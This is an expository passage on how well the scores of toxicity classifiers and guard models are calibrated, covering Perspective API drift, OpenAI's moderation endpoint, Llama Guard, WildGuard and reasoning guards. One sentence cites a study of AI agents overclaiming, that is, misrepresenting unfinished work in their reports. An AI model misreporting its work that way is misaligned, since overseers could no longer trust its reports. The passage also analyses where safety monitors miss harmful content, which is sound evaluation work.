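An update that removes false flags also changes which texts score above a fixed threshold, and Jigsaw told users that it could not announce every update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on published research by rescoring old texts with Perspective API.

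They started with RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentence openings used to test language models. A model continues each opening, Perspective scores the continuation, and any continuation that scores above 0.5 counts as toxic. The dataset's developers had also scored the openings themselves by September 2020, and 21,744 were toxic by the same rule. When the openings were scored again in February 2023, only 11,676 were toxic. These counts give a fall of 46%, although the paper reports 49%.

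Many of the changes were improvements. The score of an opening about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score of one that contained an obscenity rose from 0.11 to 0.89. No new threshold could reproduce the old results, because the second text now scores higher than the first. In total, 232 openings were newly classified as toxic, and around 10,000 were no longer classified as toxic.

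The update also changed comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, had tested 37 models with these openings, adding models over time without rescoring the earlier ones. In April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the saved continuations. The share of toxic continuations changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking. The share for OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, which moved it from 35th place to 23rd. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places although its share stayed at 10.1%.

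Papers that copy results from earlier papers have the same problem. UDDIA, a method for making a language model's output less toxic, was compared with older methods using their published scores, which came from an earlier version of Perspective. The main measure was the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over many prompts. Rescoring a few months after the paper's acceptance lowered UDDIA's average from 33.2% to 23.6%. The older methods' averages also fell, and UDDIA compared less favorably with them than it had in the paper.

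Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all texts in a comparison at the same time. For a benchmark that keeps growing, they suggest a control set of texts that the maintainers rescore whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, the maintainers should rescore every model. Rescoring with Perspective won't be possible after 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but nobody will be able to get comparable scores for new texts from language models released after that.

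Rescoring can't expose errors that both versions share. Hartmann and colleagues count 29 papers in which researchers used Perspective to filter training data and 61 in which they used it to evaluate language models. If developers use Perspective for both, filtering removes a dialect that Perspective wrongly scores as toxic from the training data, and the model then scores better in the evaluation for not producing that dialect.

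### The flags and scores of OpenAI's endpoint

OpenAI's service covers 13 categories, including harassment, hate, self-harm and instructions for illegal acts. It returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category, plus one overall flag. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, describes a score as the model's confidence that the input contains content in the category.

OpenAI's guide does not give the thresholds behind the flags or recommend any for developers who want to set their own. In its example, a frame from a war film, the service flagged the image for violence at a score of 0.86 but not for graphic violence at 0.38. If each flag comes from a threshold on the corresponding score, the threshold for violence in images is at most 0.86 and the one for graphic violence is above 0.38. OpenAI suggests starting with the overall flag and using the scores for tasks such as sending texts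 to human reviewers. It warns against treating the scores as an automatic decision to block.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the original classifier. The team wrote detailed definitions and labelling instructions, then checked the quality of the labels. Because harmful texts are rare in real traffic, the team used active learning, in which the current model helps to choose the texts that people label next. This finds rare harms efficiently, but it probably makes harmful texts far more common in the training data than in real traffic, so the classifier's probabilities would need correcting for the base rate.

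OpenAI also had to address the bias Jigsaw had found. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes artificial sentences built from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". The sentence is hateful if the subject is a demographic group and harmless if it is an object such as a black blanket. Adding 69,000 such examples raised the average AUPRC for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551 in an earlier version of the model. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold.

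### The claim that the scores are calibrated

In September 2024, OpenAI replaced the model with omni-moderation, which it built on GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) claims that the new scores more accurately represent the probability that a text violates the relevant policies, and that they will be "significantly more consistent" across future models. Both improvements would help a developer who uses a fixed threshold.

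OpenAI's announcement reports that the model improved by 42% on an internal test of 40 languages and did better in 98% of them. It compares the old and new models by AUPRC, which, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores and so can't show whether they are calibrated.

The June 2026 information sheet adds an AUPRC for each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, but gives no ECE or other measure of calibration. These values are hard to compare even as measures of ranking, because AUPRC depends on the base rate. Random scores would have an AUPRC of about 0.5 on a test set where half the texts are harmful and about 0.01 on one where 1% are harmful.

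The announcement also does not specify what mix of texts the probabilities apply to. If OpenAI fitted them to its own traffic, they would need the usual base-rate correction on a forum where the same violations are a tenth as common.

The June 2026 sheet still describes the September 2024 model, so it can't be used to check whether scores stay consistent in a successor. In its guide, OpenAI warns that it plans to keep upgrading the model and that policies built on the scores "may need recalibration over time", which here means setting the thresholds again. The guide's sample code requests "omni-moderation-latest", a name that can refer to a different model after an upgrade. Hartmann and colleagues see this as the same dependence that researchers had on Perspective. A developer could at least detect a change by using a control set of the kind Pozzobon and colleagues recommend.

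Early outside evaluations focused on how well the new model detects harm. *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024) tested it on articles, Amazon reviews, tweets, images and videos, and the software company Portkey compared it with its predecessor in *Benchmarking the new moderation model from OpenAI*. Good detection would not show whether 80% of the texts with a score of 0.8 violate the policy.

A developer can check the scores' calibration directly. If the scores are calibrated, about 320 of 400 texts with scores very close to 0.8 should be violations, and a count below 304 or above 336 would be unusual. The texts have to come from the developer's own traffic, with labels that follow OpenAI's definitions. A site that serves several languages would need a separate count for each, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out when the languages are combined.

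## Measuring and correcting the probabilities of guard models

Unlike users of Perspective or OpenAI's endpoint, developers who run an open guard model themselves can see how it produces a score. They can also check the scores against labelled texts and correct them before setting a threshold.

### From two logits to one score

A guard model reads an instruction describing the kinds of content to look for, then the text itself, and writes a verdict. Like any language model, it computes a number called a logit for every word it could write next. The score uses only the logits of the two possible verdicts:

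score = exp(z_unsafe) / [exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe)] = σ(z), where z = z_unsafe − z_safe.

Logits of 5 for "unsafe" and 2 for "safe" give z = 3 and a score of 0.953. Some guard models use other pairs of words, such as "yes" and "no".

This calculation leaves out the probability of all other words. If a model gives "unsafe" a probability of 6%, "safe" 2% and everything else 92%, the score is still 0.75. The score also depends on the wording of the instruction and on the labels in the training data, so only a test can show whether 75% of the texts with this score are harmful.

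### Confidence and accuracy on public datasets

Liu and colleagues ran such a test on nine open guard models and twelve public datasets. Six models classify both prompts and responses, and three classify only responses. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. The researchers consider an ECE above 10% poor.

The main problem was overconfidence. On WildGuardMix, a large set of prompts, most verdicts from WildGuard, Llama Guard and Llama Guard 3 had a confidence above 90%. MD-Judge and the two Aegis models were not generally overconfident. Calibration also varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Llama Guard's expected calibration error was 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation dataset but 68.1% on HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful material.

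Calibration was worse on prompts that contained jailbreaks, where WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. That F1 means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more than that share to the ECE, because confidence never exceeds 100%. More than 21 points would have to come from underconfidence, unless the two figures describe different sets of verdicts. A similar mismatch appears for Llama Guard 3 on WildGuardMix prompts, where the published error rates imply that about 18% of verdicts were wrong, but the ECE is 20.5%. The exact size of these ECEs is therefore uncertain.

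The guard models were usually better calibrated on the responses to jailbreaks than on the jailbreaks themselves, but their calibration varied with the chatbot that wrote the response. Llama Guard's ECE ranged from 10.5% for responses from Llama 2 to 49.4% for those from Solar. WildGuard's ECE still ranged from 9.2% to 37.3%, although its training responses came from a wider variety of chatbots. Some of this variation is noise, because each chatbot supplied only 33 to 69 responses, which the researchers split into 15 bins. Bins with so few verdicts have large gaps between confidence and accuracy even when a model is well calibrated. For example, a bin with a single verdict at a confidence of 0.9 has a gap of 0.1 if the verdict is right and 0.9 if it is wrong.

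Another test showed that a response's harm score can depend heavily on the prompt. Liu and colleagues took 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts and replaced every response with a single space. A blank response can't be harmful, but Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after harmless prompts and only 16.4% after harmful ones. The prompt therefore adds something like an offset to the response's score. With a threshold of 0.5, the model could block a chatbot's polite refusal just because the request was harmful.

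### Confidence in a verdict and probability of harm

A threshold applies to the probability of harm, but these ECEs pool confidence in "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. The difference matters when a model makes most of its errors in one direction. On the WildGuardMix prompts, 971 of which are harmless and 754 harmful, Llama Guard flagged only 2.4% of the harmless ones but missed 60.9% of the harmful ones. These rates imply the following counts:

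| Verdict | Prompts | Of these, harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | 318 | 295 | 93% |
| "Safe" | 1,407 | 459 | 33% |

Suppose, for simplicity, that every "unsafe" verdict had a harm score of 0.95 and every "safe" verdict had a harm score of 0.05. The 0.95 is about right, but the 0.05 is far too low. Since all verdicts have a confidence of 0.95 and 72% of them are correct, the ECE is 23%.

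Lowering every confidence to 0.72 would reduce the ECE to zero, but the harm scores would become 0.72 and 0.28, both too low. An operator who blocks only texts with a harm score above 0.8 would then let through all 318 flagged prompts, 93% of which are harmful. A better way to check a threshold is to bin texts by harm score and compare each bin's average score with the share of its texts that are harmful.

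### Five corrections

All five of the usual corrections leave the guard model itself unchanged and adjust only its scores. They differ mainly in the data they need:

| Method | Corrected score | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(z / T) | Labelled texts |
| Platt scaling | σ(az + b) | Labelled texts |
| Isotonic regression | A step function that never falls as z rises | Labelled texts, preferably many |
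| Contextual calibration | σ(z − z₀), where z₀ is the value of z for a blank text | None beyond the blank text |
| Batch calibration | σ(z − z₁), where σ(z₁) is the average score of a batch | Unlabelled texts from the traffic in question |

These methods apply the same correction to every text, so they can change what a given threshold means but can't improve the available operating points. They also don't work for a service that returns only verdicts, because they need the scores.

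**Temperature scaling** divides z by a number T, the temperature, which developers choose to maximize the probability given to the correct labels. A temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.5. With logits of 5 and 2 and T = 2, z falls from 3 to 1.5 and the score from 0.953 to 0.818. The score stays above a threshold of 0.5, as it would at any temperature, because dividing z by a positive number can't change its sign. But it falls below a threshold of 0.9. To keep flagging the same texts, an operator has to lower the threshold from 0.9 to 0.75. Temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged only at a threshold of 0.5, though papers often say that it doesn't affect accuracy without mentioning this condition.

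**Platt scaling** fits a logistic regression to z, with a scale a and a shift b. Temperature scaling is the special case without a shift, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. The shift helps when errors are mostly in one direction. In the Llama Guard example, the best temperature, about 3.1, gives scores of 0.72 and 0.28, while Platt scaling with a = 0.55 and b = 0.91 matches the observed shares of 0.93 and 0.33. Platt scaling can also change decisions at a threshold of 0.5. In this example, a text with an original score of about 0.16 gets a corrected score of 0.5.

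**Isotonic regression** assumes only that the correction never reverses the order of two scores. The usual algorithm sorts the texts by score, replaces each score with the text's label, and averages neighbouring groups wherever the values decrease. For example, six texts with the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, in order of score, get the probabilities 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. This method can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the texts, but *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) warns that it overfits more easily.

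Isotonic regression also creates ties, which leave fewer places to set a threshold. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested the three methods that need labels on small language models that state their confidence in words. Isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, while Platt scaling kept them all. The two had similar ECEs, and both did better than temperature scaling. In an extreme case, an overconfident model had an ECE of 68.7%, which temperature scaling reduced to 26.2% and Platt scaling to 3.0%. These models were answering quiz questions rather than judging harm, so the benefit may be larger or smaller for guard models.

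**Contextual calibration** was designed to remove a language model's bias towards certain answers, and it needs no labelled texts. It estimates the bias by giving the model a meaningless input, such as a space, then shifts all scores so that this input would get 0.5. If a guard model gives a space a harm score of 0.1, every text that originally scored above 0.1 ends up above 0.5.

**Batch calibration** replaces the space with a batch of real, unlabelled texts and shifts the scores so that a text with the batch's average score gets 0.5. This makes sense if about half of the batch is harmful. But in ordinary traffic, a threshold of 0.5 would flag every message that scores above average, even if only one in a thousand is harmful.

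### Results before and after correction

Liu and colleagues tested temperature scaling and the two methods that need no labels, but not Platt scaling or isotonic regression. They set each model's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which many harmless ones look harmful, and used it on all the other datasets. These are the average ECEs on prompts, in percent:

| Guard model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
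|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 24.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 29.5 |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 28.7 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 |

And these are the averages on responses:

| Guard model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
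|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 | 20.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
| Aegis Defensive | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 | 23.3 |
| Aegis Permissive | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 22.1 |
| HarmBench-Llama | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 | 19.0 |
| MD-Judge | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |
| WildGuard | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 18.6 |

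No method reduced any average below 14%. Temperature scaling was the safest method and improved most models slightly, but it made MD-Judge worse on responses, probably because that model was not overconfident beforehand.

Contextual calibration worked best on prompts for four of the six models, but it made WildGuard much worse. WildGuard gives a space a harm score of 0.005, so after the correction every prompt that originally scored above 0.005 scores above 0.5. The correction reduced the ECE to 0.2% and 0.1% on two datasets that contain only harmful prompts, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where 69% of the prompts are harmless. A classifier that flagged everything with full confidence would have ECEs of 0%, 0% and 69% on these datasets.

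This also suggests that contextual calibration may have lowered the ECE of five of the six models on jailbreak prompts simply because it raised all their harm scores, which tends to help on a dataset of attacks. The exception was Aegis Defensive, which gives a space a harm score of 0.706. Contextual calibration therefore lowers its other scores, and its ECE on jailbreak prompts rose from 40.4% to 54.5%.

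Batch calibration raised the average ECE on prompts for every model. It was especially damaging on the two datasets with only harmful prompts, where it raised WildGuard's ECE from 4.4% to 25.2% on one and from 6.3% to 30.6% on the other. Liu and colleagues suspect that it did badly because the share of harmful texts differs so much between datasets.

Temperature scaling worked better on WildGuardMix when the researchers set the temperature on 100 labelled examples from that dataset's training data instead of on XSTest. Llama Guard's ECE on prompts fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% using the XSTest temperature. Llama Guard 3's ECE on responses fell from 11.1% to 8.6%, whereas the XSTest temperature had raised it to 13.0%.

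A hundred random messages from real traffic would be much less useful, because if one message in a thousand is harmful, the sample will usually contain no harmful messages. Operators therefore have to collect extra harmful examples for the fit and then correct the probabilities for the true base rate.

*ConformalGuard* (2026) points out that temperature scaling and isotonic regression don't guarantee the false positive rate at a particular threshold, even when they fit well. It adds that neither helps much when a model produces only a handful of distinct scores. Guard models that reason before they answer often have a related problem, with most of their scores very close to 0 or 1.

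### Scoring the text under each verdict

Some developers have tried to improve the original scores instead of correcting them afterwards. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that training guard models for semantic robustness, so that paraphrasing a text changes its score less, improved calibration about as much as temperature scaling did.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, changed how the score is made. Their guard model, LLaDA-Guard, doesn't ask how likely the word "unsafe" is after a text. It asks how likely the text is if its label is "unsafe", and compares this with how likely it is if the label is "safe":

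s = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe), and score = σ(s).

By Bayes' rule, σ(s) is the probability of harm if the two likelihoods are right and half of all texts are harmful. For any other base rate π, the probability is σ(s + log(π/(1 − π))).

LLaDA-Guard uses a masked diffusion model, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text. It hides about 15% of the text, calculates the probability of the hidden words under each label, and scales the result up to the whole text. Suppose it hides 15 of 100 words and their total log-probability is 0.3 higher under "unsafe". The estimate of s is then 0.3 × 100/15 = 2, which gives a score of 0.88. By default the model averages the results from three random choices of hidden words for each label.

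On seven datasets held out of its training, LLaDA-Guard had an average ECE of 8.75%, compared with 9.5% for Llama Guard 3, 10.9% for WildGuard and 13.8% for the largest version of Qwen3Guard. LLaDA-Guard also had the lowest average Brier score, at 0.085 against 0.098 for Llama Guard 3. But it had the lowest ECE of the 13 models on only one of the seven datasets. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, its ECE was 16.0%, more than twice that of Llama Guard 3.

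On ToxicChat, a set of real prompts to a chatbot, the largest Qwen3Guard ranked texts better than LLaDA-Guard, with an AUPRC of 0.898 against 0.845. At a threshold of 0.5, however, Qwen3Guard had the lower F1, 0.689 against 0.776. A better threshold would probably remove some of this disadvantage, but an operator would need labelled data to find it.

LLaDA-Guard's scores for responses also depended less on the prompt. The researchers paired each of 250 safe responses once with a safe prompt and once with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of responses flagged was 42 percentage points higher for Qwen3Guard and 31 points higher for WildGuard, but only 6 points higher for LLaDA-Guard. ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and responses, showed almost no difference, so separate instructions may be a simpler way to solve this problem.

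It isn't clear how much of the improvement in calibration comes from the new way of scoring. Lek and colleagues also used the same trained model to predict the verdict directly, which lowered its average AUPRC from 0.916 to 0.889. However, they compared only the ranking and F1 of the two versions, not their ECE.

ECEs from different papers aren't directly comparable. On BeaverTails, a dataset of chatbot responses, WildGuard's ECE is 23.2% in the study by Liu and colleagues and 12.7% in that by Lek and colleagues. Part of the difference may come from the samples and settings the two studies used. A developer choosing between guard models should therefore compare figures from the same test.

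### Confidence thresholds on new kinds of input

Guard models increasingly judge records of AI agents' actions as well as single prompts and responses. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard model to keep its confidence reliable when the input format changes. They rewrote each of 1,000 cases from publicly available safety datasets in several formats, such as a conversation or a log of an agent's actions.

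Their calibration loss compares the model's confidence c in its verdict on one version with r, the average probability it gives the correct label on other versions of the same case:

loss = 0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)².

If the model is 95% confident about an agent log but gives the correct label an average probability of only 60% on the other versions, the loss is 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.018. If the two numbers are swapped, the loss is half as large. The developers penalize overconfidence more because an operator can send an uncertain case to a person, while an overconfident mistake goes through automatically.

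The model, UniGuard, was tested on three benchmarks in unfamiliar formats. ATBench contains logs of agents using tools, while PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench ask whether behaviour breaks a rule supplied with each example. The calibration loss reduced the ECE from 26.4% to 7.9% on ATBench, from 38.1% to 10.0% on PolicyGuardBench and from 25.4% to 5.9% on DynaBench, and it barely changed the F1.

Correcting the scores after training also helped. Temperature scaling gave ECEs of 22.4%, 20.7% and 12.3%. Thermometer, which trains a second model to predict a suitable temperature, gave 9.1%, 12.6% and 9.0%. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without the new loss, but using a single temperature was not enough to achieve it.

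Pham and colleagues then tested a confidence threshold. The system accepts a verdict if its confidence is above the threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person or a stronger model. On cases held out from their own training data, they chose the threshold with the highest F1 among those that accepted at least 80% of verdicts. They set it separately for the models with and without the calibration loss, then applied it unchanged to the three benchmarks:

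| Benchmark | Accepted, without the loss | Accepted, with the loss | F1 of accepted verdicts, without | F1 of accepted verdicts, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 34% | 73% | 87.5 | 75.0 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 42% | 78% | 79.9 | 67.2 |
| DynaBench | 41% | 76% | 85.4 | 82.3 |

An operator who had planned to review at most 20% of cases would have had to review about 60% without the loss, and between 22% and 27% with it. But the verdicts accepted with the loss were less accurate, partly because they included more of the difficult cases. The loss made the reviewers' workload more predictable in this experiment. Testing whether it also makes confidence better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones would require comparing the two models with the same share of verdicts accepted.

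Some guard services return only a verdict, with no confidence score to correct. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) train a second model to estimate the probability that a guard model's verdict is right, using only the text and the verdict. They tested this with three guard models on 13 datasets, leaving the test dataset out of training each time. The best combination had an AUROC of 0.781 for separating right verdicts from wrong ones, but its ECE was still 20.6%. Faulkner and colleagues therefore advise operators to choose thresholds from error rates measured on labelled data instead of taking the estimated probabilities literally.

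## Guard models that reason before they answer

Some newer guard models write out their reasoning about a text before they give a verdict. GuardReasoner, an open model from 2025, learned to do this from about 127,000 examples with written explanations. Reasoning can make verdicts more accurate, but it pushes nearly all scores to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold changes few verdicts.

### How reasoning saturates the scores

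The score still comes from the probabilities of the two verdict words, but the model now computes them after its own reasoning as well as the text. If the reasoning ends by concluding that a request seeks help with a crime, "unsafe" is almost the only plausible next word. With c for one chain of reasoning, the guard's overall probability of an "unsafe" verdict is

P(unsafe | text) = Σ_c P(c | text) × P(unsafe | text, c).

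A single run samples one reasoning chain c and returns only P(unsafe | text, c). If 70% of chains lead to a score of 0.999 and 30% to a score of 0.001, the probability averaged over chains is about 0.70, but each run returns either 0.999 or 0.001.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tracked how the model's score changed as it reasoned. They stopped the model after each word, added the opening of the verdict, and read off the probabilities. For one harmless prompt, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%. The average over all false flags also rose steadily, partly because false flags are by definition cases that end with a high score.

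Scores can saturate even when the reasoning doesn't support the verdict. *VERDI* (2026), a method for estimating the confidence of language models used as judges, is based on the observation that when a judge's verdict is wrong, its reasoning often contradicts that verdict while the probability of the verdict word stays near 1.

Researchers disagree about how much the reasoning contributes to the verdict. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on a guard's state at the moment of the verdict. The probe's average confidence in harm was about 0.67 both at that point and at the start of the reasoning. Generating the reasoning again and taking a majority vote changed only 5.08% of verdicts. Na concludes that the guard's verdict is fixed before it writes the reasoning. However, the vote compares only verdicts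 given after reasoning, which could all match and still differ from the verdict the guard would have given without reasoning.

### Ties at the top score

Saturation is worst when many texts share the highest score. Suppose a guard gives a score of exactly 1 to 20 of 1,000 harmless texts and 850 of 1,000 harmful ones. A threshold of 1 has a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 2%. Any higher threshold flags nothing, and any lower one has an FPR of at least 2%. With a simple threshold, an operator who needs an FPR of at most 1% can therefore meet that target only by flagging nothing.

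Flagging half of the tied texts at random would give an FPR of 1%, but the TPR would fall to 42.5%, and the system might block a message one day and pass it the next. Temperature scaling and other global corrections don't break the ties.

Some ties are caused only by rounding, and an operator can avoid them by storing the log-odds of the verdict instead of its probability. Probabilities of 0.99999 and 0.9999999 both round to 1.000, but their log-odds are 11.5 and 16.1. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, uses log-odds for this reason when language models verify claims. For one of its models, Gemma, the losing verdict was usually so improbable that it did not appear among the 100 most likely next words. In a sample that the researchers checked in full, the losing verdict's median probability was about one in ten billion. They gave up on setting a threshold for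 that model and used its default verdicts.

Log-odds also don't help if the highest-scoring texts are ranked in the wrong order. Chegini and colleagues plotted the log-odds of the reasoning model QwQ-32B and found that reasoning had spread the scores of both classes further towards the extremes, so more harmless texts had very high scores.

### ResponseGuard

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, presents a guard model without reasoning for chatbots that handle images as well as text. ResponseGuard has 2 billion parameters. It reads the request, the response and any image in one pass, condenses them into a single vector, and compares this vector with two learned "safe" reference vectors and four "harmful" ones. For each class, with K reference vectors r₁ to r_K,

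z = log[(1/K) Σₖ exp(cos(h, rₖ) / 0.2)],

where h is the vector for the input and cos measures similarity from −1 to 1. The score is σ(z_harmful − z_safe). If the similarities are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to the harmful vectors and 0.2 and 0 to the safe ones, z is 1.88 for harmful and 0.62 for safe, and the score is 0.78. The design allows scores as high as 0.99995, so it doesn't rule out saturation. Na did not test which part of it keeps the scores spread out.

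ResponseGuard had an ECE of 4.3%, which temperature scaling with a single temperature reduced to 1.5%. The comparison model, GuardReasoner-VL, was a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard trained on the same examples. 99.8% of its scores were 0 or 1, and at an FPR of 1% it kept only about a tenth of its recall. The two guards had similar F1s on responses (77.3 for ResponseGuard and 76.6 for GuardReasoner-VL), so comparing F1 alone would not have revealed the problem.

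ResponseGuard's confidence was also useful for deciding which cases to defer. Its error rate was 17.2% on all cases and 5.5% on the half with the highest confidence. It took 68 milliseconds per verdict, compared with 10.1 seconds for the reasoning guard.

These two guards differ in their underlying models and training objectives as well as in reasoning. Na's text-only study isolated the effect of reasoning by training the same 1-billion-parameter model on the same data with and without it. The F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. But the study's comparison at a strict FPR of 1% used different kinds of model, so it doesn't isolate reasoning. A small classifier trained only on labels caught 44.8% of harmful texts, and a reasoning guard caught 10.1%.

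### The same models with reasoning on and off

Chegini and colleagues compared accuracy and recall at low FPRs with reasoning switched on and off. One task was to judge whether prompts and responses were safe, using nine test sets. The other was to detect hallucinations, meaning answers that the supplied documents don't support, using six. The models included general language models, models built to reason, and models fine-tuned for one of the tasks. To switch off reasoning in models that do it by default, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section. These are some of the averages, in percent:

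| Model and task | Accuracy, reasoning on | Accuracy, off | TPR at 1% FPR, on | TPR at 1% FPR, off | TPR at 5% FPR, on | TPR at 5% FPR, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned, safety | 80.6 | 76.9 | 13.8 | 40.0 | 46.0 | 62.6 |
| QwQ-32B, safety | 80.6 | 80.4 | 8.1 | 31.7 | 40.2 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled), safety | 80.2 | 81.9 | 22.3 | 39.9 | 54.9 | 63.4 |
| Lynx-8B, fine-tuned, hallucination | 83.0 | 71.9 | 35.4 | 46.5 | 60.5 | 59.0 |
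| QwQ-32B, hallucination | 85.8 | 81.4 | 39.2 | 51.8 | 69.1 | 65.6 |

Reasoning lowered the TPR at an FPR of 1% in every row. On hallucinations, it improved accuracy considerably and slightly raised the TPR at an FPR of 5%. The benefit was much less clear on safety, where accuracy rose by almost four points for the fine-tuned model, hardly changed for QwQ-32B, and fell for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning also lowered the safety AUROC for all three models.

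The fine-tuned safety model did especially badly on XSTest and HarmBench. With reasoning, its TPR at an FPR of 5% was 2.6% on XSTest and 0.4% on HarmBench, below the 5% that random scores would reach. Large groups of tied scores could cause this, as could harmless texts with the highest scores. At the default threshold of 0.5, it caught 97.4% of the harmful texts in XSTest and 89.0% in HarmBench, but with FPRs of 17.9% and 44.1%.

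Both modes might perform worse in deployment than in the table. Each test set had its own threshold, chosen using the test examples themselves, while an operator has to choose one threshold in advance for all traffic. The estimates are also noisy for small test sets, since an FPR of 1% allows only two false flags among 200 harmless texts.

### Averaging several verdicts

One way to recover intermediate scores is to run the guard several times and use the share of "unsafe" verdicts as the score. This share estimates the overall probability in the formula above. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) reports that methods combining several outputs are well calibrated, but proposes probes as an alternative that needs less compute.

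Averaging sampled verdicts can produce only a limited number of scores. A single verdict allows two, and *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes it as a one-bit version of the underlying probability. Ten verdicts allow eleven, and ten runs of GuardReasoner-VL would take about 100 seconds of computing time per text, though they could run in parallel.

The average is also informative only if the verdicts disagree, and they rarely do. When Na generated GuardReasoner-VL's reasoning five times per input, two runs disagreed on 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. This limits how many texts can get intermediate scores. If a share q of runs returns "unsafe", two runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at least 0.18 when q is between 0.1 and 0.9. Since the average disagreement is 2.5%, at most 0.025/0.18, or 14%, of texts can have a q in that range.

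Claude Opus 4.8, a powerful general model, was similarly consistent in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). It judged each of 774 reports by AI agents eight times, deciding whether the report misrepresented unfinished work. All eight verdicts agreed for 705 reports (91.1%), so averaging the verdicts would leave most reports with tied scores.

Averaging could still help if the few texts with mixed verdicts include many of the harmless texts that would otherwise be flagged. In the earlier example, only 20 harmless texts share the top score. If 10 of them got at least one "safe" verdict in ten runs, requiring ten "unsafe" verdicts would bring the FPR down to 1%. The drop in TPR would depend on how many harmful texts also got a "safe" verdict. Neither of Na's studies measures the TPR of averaged verdicts at a strict FPR, so the benefit for guard models remains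 uncertain.

### Asking for a numeric rating

A guard can also output its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Chegini and colleagues tested this with QwQ-32B on the nine safety test sets. At an FPR of 1%, this number gave an average TPR of 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without. The probabilities of the verdict words from the same prompts gave 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without.

With reasoning, the stated confidence caught no harmful texts at an FPR of 1% on four of the nine sets in the average. Stated and probability-based scores mostly rank texts similarly, and the researchers attribute the failures to the small number of values the model uses. If a guard outputs 95 for a large group of texts, those texts are tied just as they would be at 1.000.

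Training a model to state its confidence doesn't necessarily solve this. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that one model trained this way used very few distinct confidence values. Weighting its answers by stated confidence lowered average accuracy by 0.8 percentage points compared with a majority vote.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, get finer scores by taking the mean rating, weighted by probability, as the reward model that rates answers from 1 to 9 does. A text with a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8 has a mean of 7.4, and one with a 90% chance of a 7 and a 10% chance of a 6 has a mean of 6.9. Both would get a 7 if only the most likely rating counted. In tests of predicting which of two responses people preferred, the mean did better than the most likely rating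 in 92 of 120 comparisons.

Lengthening the rating scale alone did not reliably reduce ties. When Wang and colleagues replaced a 9-point scale with a 99-point one, the share of pairs in which both items had the same most likely rating fell from 35% to 24% for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o.

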